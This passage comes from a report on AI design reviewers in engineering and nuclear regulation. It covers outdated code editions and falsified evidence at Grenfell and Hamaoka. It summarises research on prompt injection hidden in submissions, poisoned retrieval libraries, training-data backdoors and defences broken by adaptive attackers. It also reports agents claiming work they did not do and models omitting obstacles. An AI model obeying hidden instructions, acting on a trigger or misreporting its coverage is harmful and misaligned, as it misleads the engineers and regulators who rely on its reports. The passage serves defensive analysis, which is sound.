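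The software around the model can make the problem worse. In 77 percent of runs in Mankodiya's test, the AI used a program that extracts the text from a drawing and discards most of the layout. A reviewer that works this way can compare every label with the specification without checking which valve each label points to.

Testers should plant two sets of defects in drawings, one that can be found from the extracted text and one that can be found only from the lines and symbols. They should calculate a separate miss rate and upper bound for each set. If the tool does well only on the first set, the organisation can still use it to check labels and part numbers, but a person has to trace the lines and count the valves.

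## Keeping codes, standards and design records current

An AI reviewer can count every valve on a drawing correctly and still approve a test list that leaves one out, if the drawing is out of date. Suppose the designers add a 43rd valve in revision D, but the reference library still holds revision C. The test list and revision C both have 42 valves, so the reviewer finds that they agree.

The library in this example is out of date, but nobody has falsified anything in it, which makes this case different from a planted document. A library can become outdated in several ways.

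The most familiar problem is a superseded edition: the library holds a complete, official code that no longer applies. Amendments are easier to miss because they often arrive as short separate documents. A one-page amendment might replace 50 millimetres with 75 in a numbered clause and hardly mention the clause's subject. A search by meaning will rank the original clause above the amendment, and the model will receive the old number with a correct citation.

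A library can also add a change too early. The NRC's July 2026 proposal on quality assurance frameworks is an official document, but it has no legal force until the agency adopts it. If the library stores the proposal beside the current rule without marking which one is in force, the model gets two official texts that disagree.

Precedents are hard to keep current because they usually have no edition number. If a regulator approves a calculation method and later withdraws the approval, the withdrawal is in a separate letter and the text of the original approval doesn't change. A tool that compares applications with precedents, as the NRC's SimplifAI does, will treat the approval as still valid unless someone has linked the withdrawal letter to it.

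Finally, the reviewer can give an outdated answer even when the library is current, because the model learned an older rule in training. Older editions have had more time to appear in textbooks, reports and web pages, so their numbers are probably more common in the training data. Testers can check for this by changing a number in a test copy of the library to a value that no edition has contained. If the reviewer still answers with a published number, it is using its training instead of the library.

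### Why the newest edition can be wrong

An AI reviewer needs more than the latest edition of each code and standard. A building or plant usually has to meet its governing edition, which is the one that applied when the authorities approved it.

American states and cities adopt editions of the International Building Code, a model code, often years after publication. The 2018 edition references the 2014 edition of ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's rules for concrete buildings, while the 2021 edition references the 2019 rules. Two neighbouring towns can therefore apply different concrete rules to identical buildings at the same time.

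The difference can decide whether a design passes. Consider a thick concrete slab that spans in one direction and has no stirrups, the steel loops that help a slab resist shear near its supports. Let *f* be the concrete's strength (4,000 pounds per square inch), *b* the width of the strip under study (12 inches), *d* the depth down to the main steel (30 inches) and *r* the ratio of steel to concrete (0.006). The simplified formula in the 2014 edition gives the allowable shear force in pounds as

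*V* = 0.75 × 2 × √*f* × *b* × *d*.

The 2019 edition gives

*V* = 0.75 × 8 × *s* × ∛*r* × √*f* × *b* × *d*, where *s* = √(2 / (1 + *d*/10)).

The factor *s* reduces the allowance for deep slabs, because tests showed that deep members without stirrups fail at lower stresses than shallow ones. For this slab, the 2014 edition allows about 34,200 pounds per foot of width and the 2019 edition about 17,600. If the loads produce 25,000 pounds, the slab passes under the 2014 edition and fails under the 2019 edition.

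A reviewer will miss this defect if it applies the 2014 rules in a town that has adopted the 2021 building code. If it applies the 2019 rules in a town still on the 2018 building code, it will wrongly report a code violation. An engineer there would probably still want to know that the slab falls short of the later rules, since it is equally strong in both towns. The best output is a verdict under the governing edition, with a separate note that a later edition is stricter.

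Several code editions can apply to a nuclear plant at once, so no single cut-off date will identify the right edition for everything in it. Pumps and pressure vessels generally stay with the edition of the mechanical engineering code that applied when they were built, while the programme for inspecting them in service has to adopt later editions at set intervals. The NRC's backfitting rule limits when the agency can impose new requirements on a plant it has already approved.

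### One stale clause and forty designs

Suppose a company designs 40 buildings with this slab, all in towns that have adopted the 2021 code, but its AI reviewer's library holds only the 2014 concrete rules. The reviewer passes all 40. Running it five more times gives the same approvals because every run uses the same outdated clause, so anyone who judges the tool by its consistency will be falsely reassured.

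A tired engineer with the right code makes a different pattern of mistakes. An engineer who misses this defect 20 percent of the time would pass about eight of the 40 slabs, and the 32 catches would be a strong reason to recheck the others. Even an engineer who misses it 80 percent of the time has only about a one in 7,500 chance of missing it in all 40. Engineers who work from an old code book make the same mistake as the AI, but the engineers in a large company may not all have the same old book.

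An average miss rate does not show this difference. Let *q* be the chance of missing the defect in any one of *n* designs. The expected number of missed defects is *nq* whether the misses are independent or all depend on one clause. The variance is *nq*(1 − *q*) if the misses are independent, but *n* times as large, or *n*²*q*(1 − *q*), if they all depend on one clause.

If an AI reviewer checks 40 designs, each with a defect it has a 5 percent chance of missing, an average of two defects will escape. When the misses are independent, the number is usually between zero and five. When every review relies on the same clause, and the 5 percent is the chance that the clause is out of date, the average is still two, but there is a 95 percent chance that no defects escape and a 5 percent chance that all 40 do. The company could then have several good years before discovering the problem.

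Engineers can find a stale clause quickly by checking designs against a copy of the governing code from its publisher instead of the library. An engineer who fully reviews one of the 40 designs this way has an 80 percent chance of catching the defect, given the 20 percent miss rate above. Reviewing two designs raises the chance to 96 percent. The acceptance test will not catch the defect if the testers wrote their answer key from the same library.

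### Experiments with outdated and conflicting text

The largest experiment on outdated retrieval used general knowledge. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 to find facts that had changed, and used a language model to write questions, each with a current answer and an outdated one. It tested three models on 10,000 of these questions.

In one part of the experiment, the model received a passage with the current answer and several passages on similar subjects that didn't answer the question. In another part, it also received an outdated passage. The table compares cases with four passages in total.

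| Model | Correct, without outdated passage | Correct, with one | Wrong, without outdated passage | Wrong, with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% | 80.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 68.5% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases the model expressed uncertainty. One outdated passage roughly tripled the rate of wrong answers for the largest model and did more damage to the smaller ones. This happened even though the correct passage was always present and the instructions included the current date, the date of each passage and a direction to prefer the latest information. Dating the passages is therefore weak protection if the model can ignore the dates.

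Changing the order of the passages did not reliably fix the problem. Putting the newest first raised the largest model's correct answers to 88.0 percent but lowered Qwen's to 40.8 percent.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents out of the search results. An ordinary keyword search put a current document in the top five results for 87 percent of questions and an outdated one for 88 percent. After they adjusted the search to favour recent documents, outdated ones still appeared for about 50 percent of questions, and current ones for 70 percent. This adjustment could harm design review because it ranks the governing edition lower whenever that edition is old.

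The models gave more wrong answers when the search found only outdated passages than when it found nothing useful, because in the second case they tended to answer "I don't know". A library that holds only a superseded edition of a standard may therefore be worse than one that holds no edition.

The three models are small and old, and current ones would probably score much higher. The researchers list as a limitation that their outdated documents are less varied than outdated material on the web, because most come from earlier versions of the same article and so closely resemble one another. That similarity makes the test more relevant to engineering codes, since successive editions repeat most of their text.

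Recent work on coding agents suggests that better models detect conflicts but do not always resolve them correctly. These agents start each session by reading an instruction file that describes the project's conventions. Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each added a feature to every project.

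The agents followed the stale file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the disagreement in all but one of its 80 runs but still followed the file. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI changed the existing code to match the file, and the project's tests failed after 17 of those rewrites. Wu attributes the agents' preference for the file to the model receiving it as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower.

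Retrieved passages often reach an AI reviewer as tool output too. If Wu is right, an old line in the reviewer's standing instructions, such as "apply the 2014 concrete rules", could lead it to apply outdated rules even when its library is current, so the instructions need the same edition control as the codes.

Wu largely fixed the problem with one sentence that gave the existing code precedence, which raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. An engineering company can't simply copy that sentence, because what already exists may be the defect. If a pump in the plant differs from the licence, someone may have to change the pump. The instructions should state which document takes precedence for each kind of question and require the reviewer to report every conflict as a finding.

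In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Assunção (2026) took three stale instructions from real software projects and analysed 732 agent runs on 22 maintenance tasks. The agents followed the stale guidance when it was relevant, sometimes even when correct information was available elsewhere. They generally recovered from the immediate failures, which in one case took about two extra steps per run, but no agent repaired the instruction file.

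Outdated information is harder for design reviewers to notice than for coding agents. A coding agent that uses an obsolete folder name soon gets an error message, but a reviewer that uses the 2014 shear formula gets a plausible number and no warning.

### When the document isn't there

A missing document would do little harm if the reviewer always reported it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests these models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, according to the system card highlights discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

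GPT-6.2 Astra was also the best model at reading pictures in Kelly's test, so a company might well choose it to review drawings. If the model's library lacks the fire code, its report might list no fire defects, and an engineer couldn't tell from the report that the code was missing.

Reviewers can also skip documents they do have. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text and compared their final reports with logs of what they had done. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four fifths of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. So in slightly more than half of all runs, the user got an incomplete review without being told.

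Runs with such claims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that opened every file. Dividing the work among several subagents increased coverage but did not fix the misleading reports.

An organisation can tell the reviewer to list missing and unread documents, and OpenAI's experience suggests that this helps. But the organisation should use the retrieval software's log to determine which documents the reviewer opened. An ordinary program can compare that log with the list of required documents.

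### Millstone

Design records often failed to match the plants they described long before anyone used AI to read them. The best-known American case is Millstone, a nuclear station in Connecticut whose three reactors Northeast Utilities operated in the 1990s.

The safety analysis report for Unit 1 described a normal refuelling in which workers moved about a third of the fuel into a storage pool. In practice they routinely moved all of it, and sometimes began sooner after shutdown than the analysis assumed. Moving more fuel sooner puts more heat into the pool, and the analysis of the pool's cooling did not treat this as normal practice. George Galatis, an engineer at the company, raised the problem internally and petitioned the NRC in 1995. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996.

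Investigators then found that the mismatch went well beyond the fuel pool and the other units had similar problems. By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were out of service. In August the NRC ordered the company to have an independent team check its corrections before any restart. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again.

The NRC also had to consider whether other plants had departed from their design bases. In October 1996 it wrote to the owners of operating reactors and required them to explain why they were confident that their equipment and procedures matched those bases. The letters were part of the increased scrutiny that led to the jump in reported design errors in 1996 and 1997.

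An AI reviewer with Unit 1's safety analysis report would have read a coherent account of a refuelling that moved a third of the fuel, and could have checked the heat calculation and found it correct. To discover that the plant's practice differed from the report, it would have needed refuelling records, operating procedures, or information from someone who had watched a refuelling. Somebody would still have had to decide whether to change the practice or redo the analysis and seek approval for it.

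### Controls on the library

Each code, drawing set or group of precedents should have one named owner, who subscribes to the publisher's notices, loads amendments and marks withdrawals. Assunção's agents worked around stale files and left them unchanged, so it would be unwise to expect the AI reviewer to maintain its own library.

When retrieval software splits a code into passages, only one passage includes the title page that gives the edition. Each passage therefore needs its own label giving the document, edition, amendment, status (proposed, in force or withdrawn), the dates between which it applies and the facilities it covers.

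The design file should list the governing edition for each part of the plant or building, so that the software can remove every other edition before the search begins. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that this is safer than showing the model two editions and instructing it to use the right one. If the organisation also wants warnings about newer rules, it can run a separate search for them and label the results as information.

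Test questions with known answers work best for clauses that differ between editions, such as the allowable shear in thick slabs. A question about a clause that never changed will get the right answer from any edition, so it can't show whether the library is out of date. Someone should take the answers from the publisher's copy and run the questions after every change to the library or the model.

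A small sample of questions is not enough to find outdated clauses. Suppose an update changes 500 clauses and the library still has the old text for five of them. Testing 50 of the changed clauses at random has about a 41 percent chance of including at least one of the five. Publishers often supply a list of changes, and a program can use it to check every changed clause.

**The reviewer should refuse a check when the governing edition is missing.** Before the review starts, an ordinary program should compare the design file's list of governing documents with the library. If the file lists the 2019 concrete rules and the library doesn't have them, the reviewer should mark every concrete check as "not checked" and send it to a person rather than use the 2014 rules. Testers can try this by removing a document from a copy of the library and seeing whether the report marks the affected checks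 as "not checked". Refusals slow the review, and engineers under a deadline will be tempted to switch them off, so the tool should need the document owner's permission to go ahead without the governing edition.

When a rule changes, the owner has to find out whether the change applies to designs that authorities have already approved. Often it doesn't, because the earlier edition still governs them. But if the library was wrong, the company should recheck every design that the reviewer compared with the wrong clause.

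This is only practical if the software recorded which passages it used for every check, including the checks that the design passed. The structural design system for Chinese codes, when it checks detailing, looks up a clause to cite only after a check fails. If a company's software handled shear checks the same way, the company couldn't pick out the 40 slabs affected by a stale shear rule and might have to go through its entire archive.

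### Idaho's shared design database

Idaho National Laboratory is developing a shared design database that would provide some of these controls. Lund, O'Rear and colleagues explain why in *Framework for a Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. Nuclear engineers usually export their reports and drawings as PDF files, and the regulator and other teams work from those. The original files can keep changing, so the exported copies soon become outdated, and tracing one change by hand through thousands of documents is error-prone.

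In the proposed system, each value is stored in one place, and other documents link to it instead of holding a copy. If a new analysis changes a value, the software sends the change to the responsible engineer and, once the engineer approves it, updates every linked document. The system records the version and time of each change and takes a locked snapshot at the end of each design phase. An AI reviewer should work from such a snapshot, because its approval of a design that is still changing may be out of date a day later.

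The National Reactor Innovation Center plans to connect the DeepLynx Nexus database to the Microsoft drafting tool from its case study. The tool would first work from uploaded files, then from copies stored in the database, and finally from live project data. The center would use the same sources at each stage, so any differences in the drafts should be easier to trace to the connection. It also intends to test prompts about information the library doesn't contain.

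This paper is a plan for writing safety documents and contains no results. It identifies gaps in the source documents as a risk and proposes handling them by comparing drafts with an approved document and consulting the people who know the design. It doesn't propose planting an outdated source to see whether the tool uses it. The framework can import federal regulations, but an engineer still has to decide which edition governs each component.

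Shared data also makes some mistakes harder to notice. When people copy numbers by hand, a mistake in one document often conflicts with the other documents. In a linked system, an engineer who approves a wrong pump capacity puts it into the calculation, the drawing and the safety report at once, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. For values that matter to safety, the reviewer therefore also needs the manufacturer's test certificate or a measurement taken at the plant.

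## Guarding against falsified and planted material

A manufacturer's test certificate can expose a wrong value in a linked design database, but only if the certificate is accurate. Companies have sometimes falsified such evidence. People can also mislead an AI reviewer without altering the evidence, by changing the reviewer's library, instructions or training.

| Route | Who could use it | Access it takes | What the AI reviewer would report |
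|---|---|---|---|
| False evidence in the submission | The applicant, a supplier or a test laboratory | Control over the tests, or over which results the applicant submits | The design passes, with a correct citation to a false result |
| An altered document in the reference library | An insider, an intruder, or an outside body whose documents the library imports | Permission to add or change library files | The design meets a limit that isn't the real one |
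| Instructions hidden in a submitted file | Anyone who writes or edits part of the package | None beyond the ability to submit a file | Fewer defects than it would otherwise list, perhaps none |
| Corrupted training data | Anyone whose web pages or files end up in the training data | A website, or access to the files a company uses to adapt a model | Normal findings, until a document contains the attacker's trigger |

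False evidence is the oldest of these problems, and it has defeated human reviewers for years at a time.

### Fire tests for Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fridge caught fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London. The fire spread up the outside of the building through cladding added in a refurbishment, and 72 people died. The BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* lists "systematic dishonesty" by the makers of the cladding and insulation among the main findings of the public inquiry, which published its final report in September 2024.

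The cladding panels, made by Arconic, had a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic. Builders could rivet them on as flat sheets or fold them into shallow boxes called cassettes, which burned much worse. Arconic knew this from its own tests in the mid-2000s, when a cassette sample failed Test 5B. The British Board of Agrément, which certifies building products, did not receive that result. Its certificate gave the panels a B grade for their reaction to fire, and an Arconic employee sent the certificate to the team refurbishing the tower, which used cassettes.

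Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two the cladding products* reports that Arconic's president, Claude Schmidt, accepted under questioning by the inquiry's lawyer that no one would have known about the failed test if the fire had never happened. Arconic maintained that its cladding could be used safely, that the certificate covered only flat sheets, and that it had no part in the tower's design.

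Celotex, which made the insulation behind the panels, passed a large-scale fire test in 2014 with fire-resisting boards placed where they would help, and the test report did not mention the boards. The Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, "was complicit in that strategy", according to the inquiry's chairman, quoted in the NZ Herald. A third company, Kingspan, kept selling its insulation on the basis of a 2005 test after changing the product's composition in 2006.

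The certificates mattered because other people relied on them instead of checking the tests. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* says they were a powerful marketing tool by the time of the refurbishment. According to The Construction Index's *Grenfell conclusions systematic dishonesty and widespread incompetence*, the inquiry accepted that manufacturers had deceived the Board of Agrément, but it also blamed the Board and another certifier, Local Authority Building Control, for not examining the information they received carefully enough.

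An AI reviewer with the refurbishment documents could not have discovered Test 5B, the hidden boards or the changed composition, because the documents left them out. But it might have found that the evidence did not apply to this building. Celotex's test wall had cement-based outer panels, while the tower's panels had a plastic core. A reviewer that listed every layer of the tested wall and compared it with the drawings would have reported the mismatch. It could also have reported a mismatch in the cladding if the certificate stated clearly that it covered only flat sheets.

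A check that the tested item matches the drawings is worth including in every review that relies on test evidence. A compliance check that only looks for a valid certificate can skip this step.

### Earthquake waves for Hamaoka

The second case comes from Chubu Electric, a Japanese utility that wanted to restart units 3 and 4 of its Hamaoka nuclear plant. Before a restart, a plant owner has to establish the strongest ground motion the site could experience. Engineers check the buildings, pipes and equipment against that figure, so if it is too low, those checks can all be correct and still pass a weak design.

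Part of the estimate came from computer simulations of earthquakes on particular faults. Nobody knows exactly how a fault will break, so each simulation uses random numbers and produces different seismic waves. Chubu told the regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, that it generated 20 sets of waves for each case and chose the one closest to their average as the representative.

Chubu Electric's *Report on Inappropriateness in the Formulation of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (2026), which the company submitted in March, says that from about 2012 at the latest, staff produced many groups of 20 (100 groups, for example) and picked the group whose representative they preferred. They went further in 2018. The regulator had asked the company to consider a nearby fault and to assume that earthquakes could start 5 kilometres below the surface instead of 8, and no group gave a suitable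 representative under these harsher assumptions.

Staff then put all the waves (about 2,000 in the report's example) into a spreadsheet and kept those that stayed within the shaking the plant was already designed for. They picked one of these, then selected 19 others so that the first would be closest to the average. For some combined earthquakes, they first confirmed the choice with colleagues responsible for the seismic design of the plant's equipment and structures.

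They may have changed methods because building a group around a chosen wave can give a much lower average than picking the lowest of many random groups. Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number gives each wave's strength, with a standard deviation of 20 percent around the true average. The average of 20 random waves then has a standard deviation of 20 / √20, or about 4.5 percent, and the lowest of 100 such averages will typically be about 11 percent too low. But among the 2,000 individual waves in those groups, about 45 will be at least 40 percent too low, and the average of a group built around one of those can be nearly as far off. These percentages are invented, and Chubu said in March that it had not established how the selection affected its results.

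Several checks failed to stop this. Quality assurance staff compared the submissions with the supporting evidence, and another person gave final approval. In June 2018 the company added experts from outside the ground-motion team, after the regulator complained that the company's documents lacked evidence. But a handful of people reviewed the choice of waves without recording their reasons, and the company gave the contractor much of its direction in meetings and emails. The regulator broadly accepted the ground motion in September 2023.

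Colleagues in the department had objected repeatedly since August 2018 that the documents did not match what staff were doing. Whistleblowers also raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, which senior managers dismissed, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

The regulator learned of the problem from a tip in February 2025 (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026). It began questioning Chubu in May and asked in October to see the contractor's original reports. After Chubu staff looked at those reports, they told the company's compliance office that they could not reasonably explain the contents to the regulator. Chubu admitted the problem to the regulator in December and to the public in January 2026.

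By then, Nuclear Engineering International reports, Chubu had collected and rewritten data after the questioning began, affecting 69 of the 225 cases, and staff had sometimes chosen from nearly 30,000 data points. In September, an outside committee concluded that at least 208 of the 225 cases involved improper practices, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The company withdrew its restart applications, and its president and chairman resigned.

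### What comparing the Hamaoka documents would have found

An AI reviewer with only the submission would have seen 20 waves, their average and a representative wave close to that average. It could have recalculated the average, confirmed the choice and passed the case, because staff had selected the numbers so that they agreed.

The contractor's reports would have helped. In an extract that Chubu Electric reproduces, the contractor notes that it had swapped waves for two of the faults. An AI asked to compare that note with the submission would very probably have reported a conflict. Chubu's summary of the report counts 105 cases in which the contractor's papers show staff picking a favourable group, and 3 in which they show a group built around a chosen wave. The papers leave 77 cases unclear, and the other 40 reused random numbers from related cases.

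The more serious practice was the hardest to detect from the papers. Staff told investigators they had built a group around a chosen wave in 80 cases, and the papers confirm fewer than one in twenty of these. The papers also omit the waves that staff rejected. Even so, 108 cases contained a clear conflict, which is enough to start an investigation.

Kamisawa (2026) argues in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* that the regulator should at least have checked the supporting data. Kamisawa writes for a group that campaigns against nuclear power, but the contractor's reports support the argument, and the regulator plans to consider improvements to its review process.

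It could also have rerun the simulations. In the simplified example, simulating 2,000 new waves with the regulator's own random numbers would estimate the true average to within about half a percent. A group 40 percent below that average would be nine standard deviations out, which chance can't explain. A group 11 percent below would be 2.5 standard deviations out, which happens by chance less than 1 percent of the time. One such group might pass as bad luck, but a hundred would not. Real waves have three directions and many frequencies, so rerunning the actual simulations takes specialists and the company's full fault model.

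Comparing documents can still help. By March 2026, Chubu staff had checked about 44,000 pages of other submissions for unit 4 against the supporting evidence, and had searched about 78,000 pages of that evidence for improper instructions to contractors. They found no similar cases, though some of the checking was unfinished. An AI reviewer could do much of this work faster. But Chubu acknowledges that some misconduct may leave no sign in technical documents.

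### Planted passages in the reference library

In the Hamaoka case, the documents in the regulator's own library were sound. Someone who can change that library doesn't need to falsify a test result, because they can falsify the limit that the reviewer compares it with.

The best-known experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), shaped later work but is now mainly of historical interest. Zou, Geng and colleagues planted false passages in collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts and asked language models general-knowledge questions. Five planted passages per question were enough to produce the attacker's chosen answer at least about 90 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the time in the smallest collection.

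The collection's size gave so little protection because the search passed on only the five closest matches, and the planted passages could fill all five. The attackers had to know the question in advance and be able to add text, but they did not need access to the search software's internals.

A design reviewer's questions are easier to predict than a member of the public's. Anybody in the industry can guess that a reviewer will look up the allowable leak rate. Adding text to the reviewer's library should be harder, at least if it is a library of codes with one named owner. A library that automatically imports suppliers' manuals or event reports from other companies has many more possible authors, and is closer to the conditions in the experiment.

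A more capable model may not help much, because if all the retrieved passages give the same false limit, a model that reads them perfectly will report it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests getting a separate answer from each passage and then combining the answers, so that a few bad passages can't control the result. This works when many accurate passages contain the answer. In engineering, however, the governing limit may appear in just one clause, so two planted passages would outvote it.

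Zhang, Xin and colleagues compared 13 attacks and 7 defences in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). The attacks worked well on standard sets of questions but much less well on expanded versions of them, so the earlier success rates probably overstate the danger in some settings. But none of the defences reliably protected the systems. For a safety library, it is therefore better to control who can add documents than to rely on software to recognise poisoned ones.

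### Instructions hidden in a submission

A language model receives its instructions and the document it is reviewing as text, and it can confuse the two. If a submitted file contains an instruction to the reviewer, the model may follow it.

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 scientific papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, that contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. The authors had hidden the instructions with white text or tiny type. One author defended the practice as a trap for human reviewers who broke the rules by handing their work to an AI.

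In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) then tested whether such instructions work by having a range of models write roughly 1,000 reviews of conference papers. Simple hidden instructions raised the share of recommended acceptances to as much as 100 percent. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95 percent of the time without any instruction, so the attack could barely raise their rates. Their low bar for acceptance is a separate problem, and it might be the bigger one for a design reviewer.

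An instruction's effect can also depend on its language. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing* (2025), Theocharopoulos and colleagues put equivalent instructions in four languages into about 500 accepted papers. The English, Japanese and Chinese versions changed scores and decisions substantially, while the Arabic version had little or no effect. A company that tests its reviewer only in English could therefore miss a weakness to instructions in other languages, which a foreign supplier's package might contain.

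These were paper reviews, which end in a general judgement about quality. A design reviewer that has to answer 200 specific questions may be harder to sway, or a hidden instruction may suppress one finding that nobody expects. Testers can measure the effect by taking documents with planted defects, adding a hidden instruction to half the copies and comparing the miss rates.

Defences that try to recognise hostile text have a poor record against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Newer models are probably more resistant, but a supplier's claim to block such attacks means little unless the testers knew how the defence worked and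 tried to beat it.

An applicant who hides instructions in a file takes a considerable risk, because the file stays on record under the applicant's name. But the person who hides them may instead work several companies up the supply chain. A valve supplier's data sheet can pass through a contractor and a reactor developer before it reaches the regulator, and both might fail to check it for hidden white text.

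### Corrupted training data

The last route is through training data. Someone puts documents on the web, a developer collects them to train a model, and the model learns to behave differently when its input contains a certain trigger. This leaves nothing suspicious in the library and perhaps only an odd phrase in the submission.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to corrupt models of every size tested. A hundred documents did not work reliably. In this study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the planted documents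 made up about 0.00016 percent of its training text. The result overturned researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to corrupt.

In the main experiment, the trigger made the models produce gibberish, which an engineer would notice at once. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could be enough to train a reviewer to do something subtler, such as quietly passing a certain supplier's valves. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones. An attacker would have to plant the documents long before the review, get them past the developer's filters and hope that later training did not remove the effect.

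The risk may be greater when a company adapts a model to its own work with a few thousand old reviews. Because the company controls those files, an outsider would have trouble reaching them, but an employee might not. However, there are few enough files for someone to inspect, whereas a customer usually can't inspect the data behind a commercial model.

An ordinary acceptance test won't reveal a trigger phrase that isn't in the test documents. The model could find all 60 planted defects in the test and still approve a defective design that contains the phrase.

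### Defences and their costs

Signed sources are a sensible place to start. A digital signature is a code that the issuer computes from a file with a secret key, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. If Chubu's contractor had signed and dated its data files on delivery, anyone with the originals could have seen which ones Chubu rewrote. The work is mostly organisational, because publishers and laboratories have to issue signatures and someone has to manage the keys. Old scanned reports have no signatures, so a person must compare them with the issuer's copy. False statements can also be signed, as the laboratory that tested Celotex's insulation could have done with its misleading report. Signatures also don't prevent hidden instructions in a genuine submission or corruption of the model itself.

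The software should keep submitted files separate from trusted ones. The AI reviewer should take its limits only from the reference library, even when the applicant quotes the engineering code, and nothing in a submission should be able to change the library or the reviewer's instructions. This takes some software work and extra searching, but it prevents an applicant's version of a rule from becoming the standard for the applicant's own design. The submitted evidence can still be false, and because the model has to read the submission, it can still follow instructions hidden there. A corrupted library or model also remains a threat.

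Converting submissions to plain content exposes many hidden sentences. The software turns each page into an image, reads only what a person could see, compares this with the text stored in the file, and sends any difference to an engineer. Many differences will be harmless, since drawings often have hidden layers and old comments, and reading numbers from images introduces errors. Misreading a 3 as an 8 could make a safe value look unsafe, or the reverse. The conversion does not catch an instruction in ordinary print on page 600 of an appendix, nor does it catch false results, false library entries, or triggers that consist of normal words.

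Checks against raw test data cost the most, but they are the main protection against false evidence. The reviewer's organisation should get the original files directly from the laboratory or contractor, and a list of every test or simulation the company ordered, including failures and repeats. A complete list of Arconic's fire tests would have included test 5B. This may require new contract terms and weeks of specialists' time, and companies will object that failed tests are commercially sensitive. If the laboratory is part of the deception, someone independent has to watch the test or repeat it. Raw test data don't protect against the other three routes, although an engineer who works from them may notice that a limit or a finding looks wrong.

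Keeping a second copy of the library is a comparatively inexpensive way to detect unexplained changes. One administrator maintains the working copy and another keeps a locked one. Before every review, a program compares the digital fingerprints of each file in the two copies, and the review stops if it finds an unexplained change. Each legitimate update requires two people, which will slow urgent amendments. The comparison can't detect a false document that both administrators accepted, and it doesn't protect against false evidence, hidden instructions or a corrupted model.

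Finally, people should check the originals for a random sample of the items the AI reviewer has passed. This works well when falsification is widespread, as it was at Hamaoka, where the contractor's reports showed one of the two practices directly in 108 of 225 cases. If the regulator had chosen five cases at random and asked for the reports behind them, it would have had about a 96 percent chance of getting at least one such case.

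A random sample is much less likely to catch a single false document. If a design relies on 200 test reports and one is false, checking ten at random has a 5 percent chance of including it. The organisation should therefore always check the originals for the few results that matter most, such as the fire test of a tall building's cladding, and sample the rest. The sample should come from real submissions, not test documents, because only a real submission would contain an attacker's trigger. Even then, sampling could miss a rare trigger for years.

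The people who do the calculations may know about a deception long before any reviewer could find it. At Hamaoka, they had complained for more than six years before a tip reached the regulator. An organisation that introduces an AI reviewer should give employees and contractors a way to report concerns to someone outside the department responsible, and let that person demand the original data.

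## Combining human and AI reviewers whose mistakes overlap

Most organisations that introduce an AI reviewer will also have an engineer check the same documents. Each can catch defects that the other misses, but the benefit is easy to overestimate.

A defect escapes the pair only if both miss it. If the engineer accepts every correct flag, the chance of this is

P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed).

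The engineer's ordinary miss rate is the right second factor only if the defects the AI misses are no harder for the engineer than other defects, and if the engineer reads just as carefully after the AI has reported nothing. The table uses illustrative figures for an engineer who misses 20 percent of defects when working alone.

| AI misses | Of those, the engineer misses | The pair misses |
|---|---|---|
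| 15% | 20% (independent misses) | 3% |
| 15% | 60% | 9% |
| 30% | 80% | 24% |

When a trusting engineer works with a weak AI that misses 30 percent of defects, 24 percent escape, compared with 20 percent for the engineer alone. The pair does worse than the engineer alone whenever the fraction of the AI's misses that the engineer also misses is larger than the engineer's own miss rate divided by the AI's, which is two thirds here. This can't happen with the AI that misses 15 percent, because the pair would miss only 15 percent even if the engineer missed everything the AI missed.

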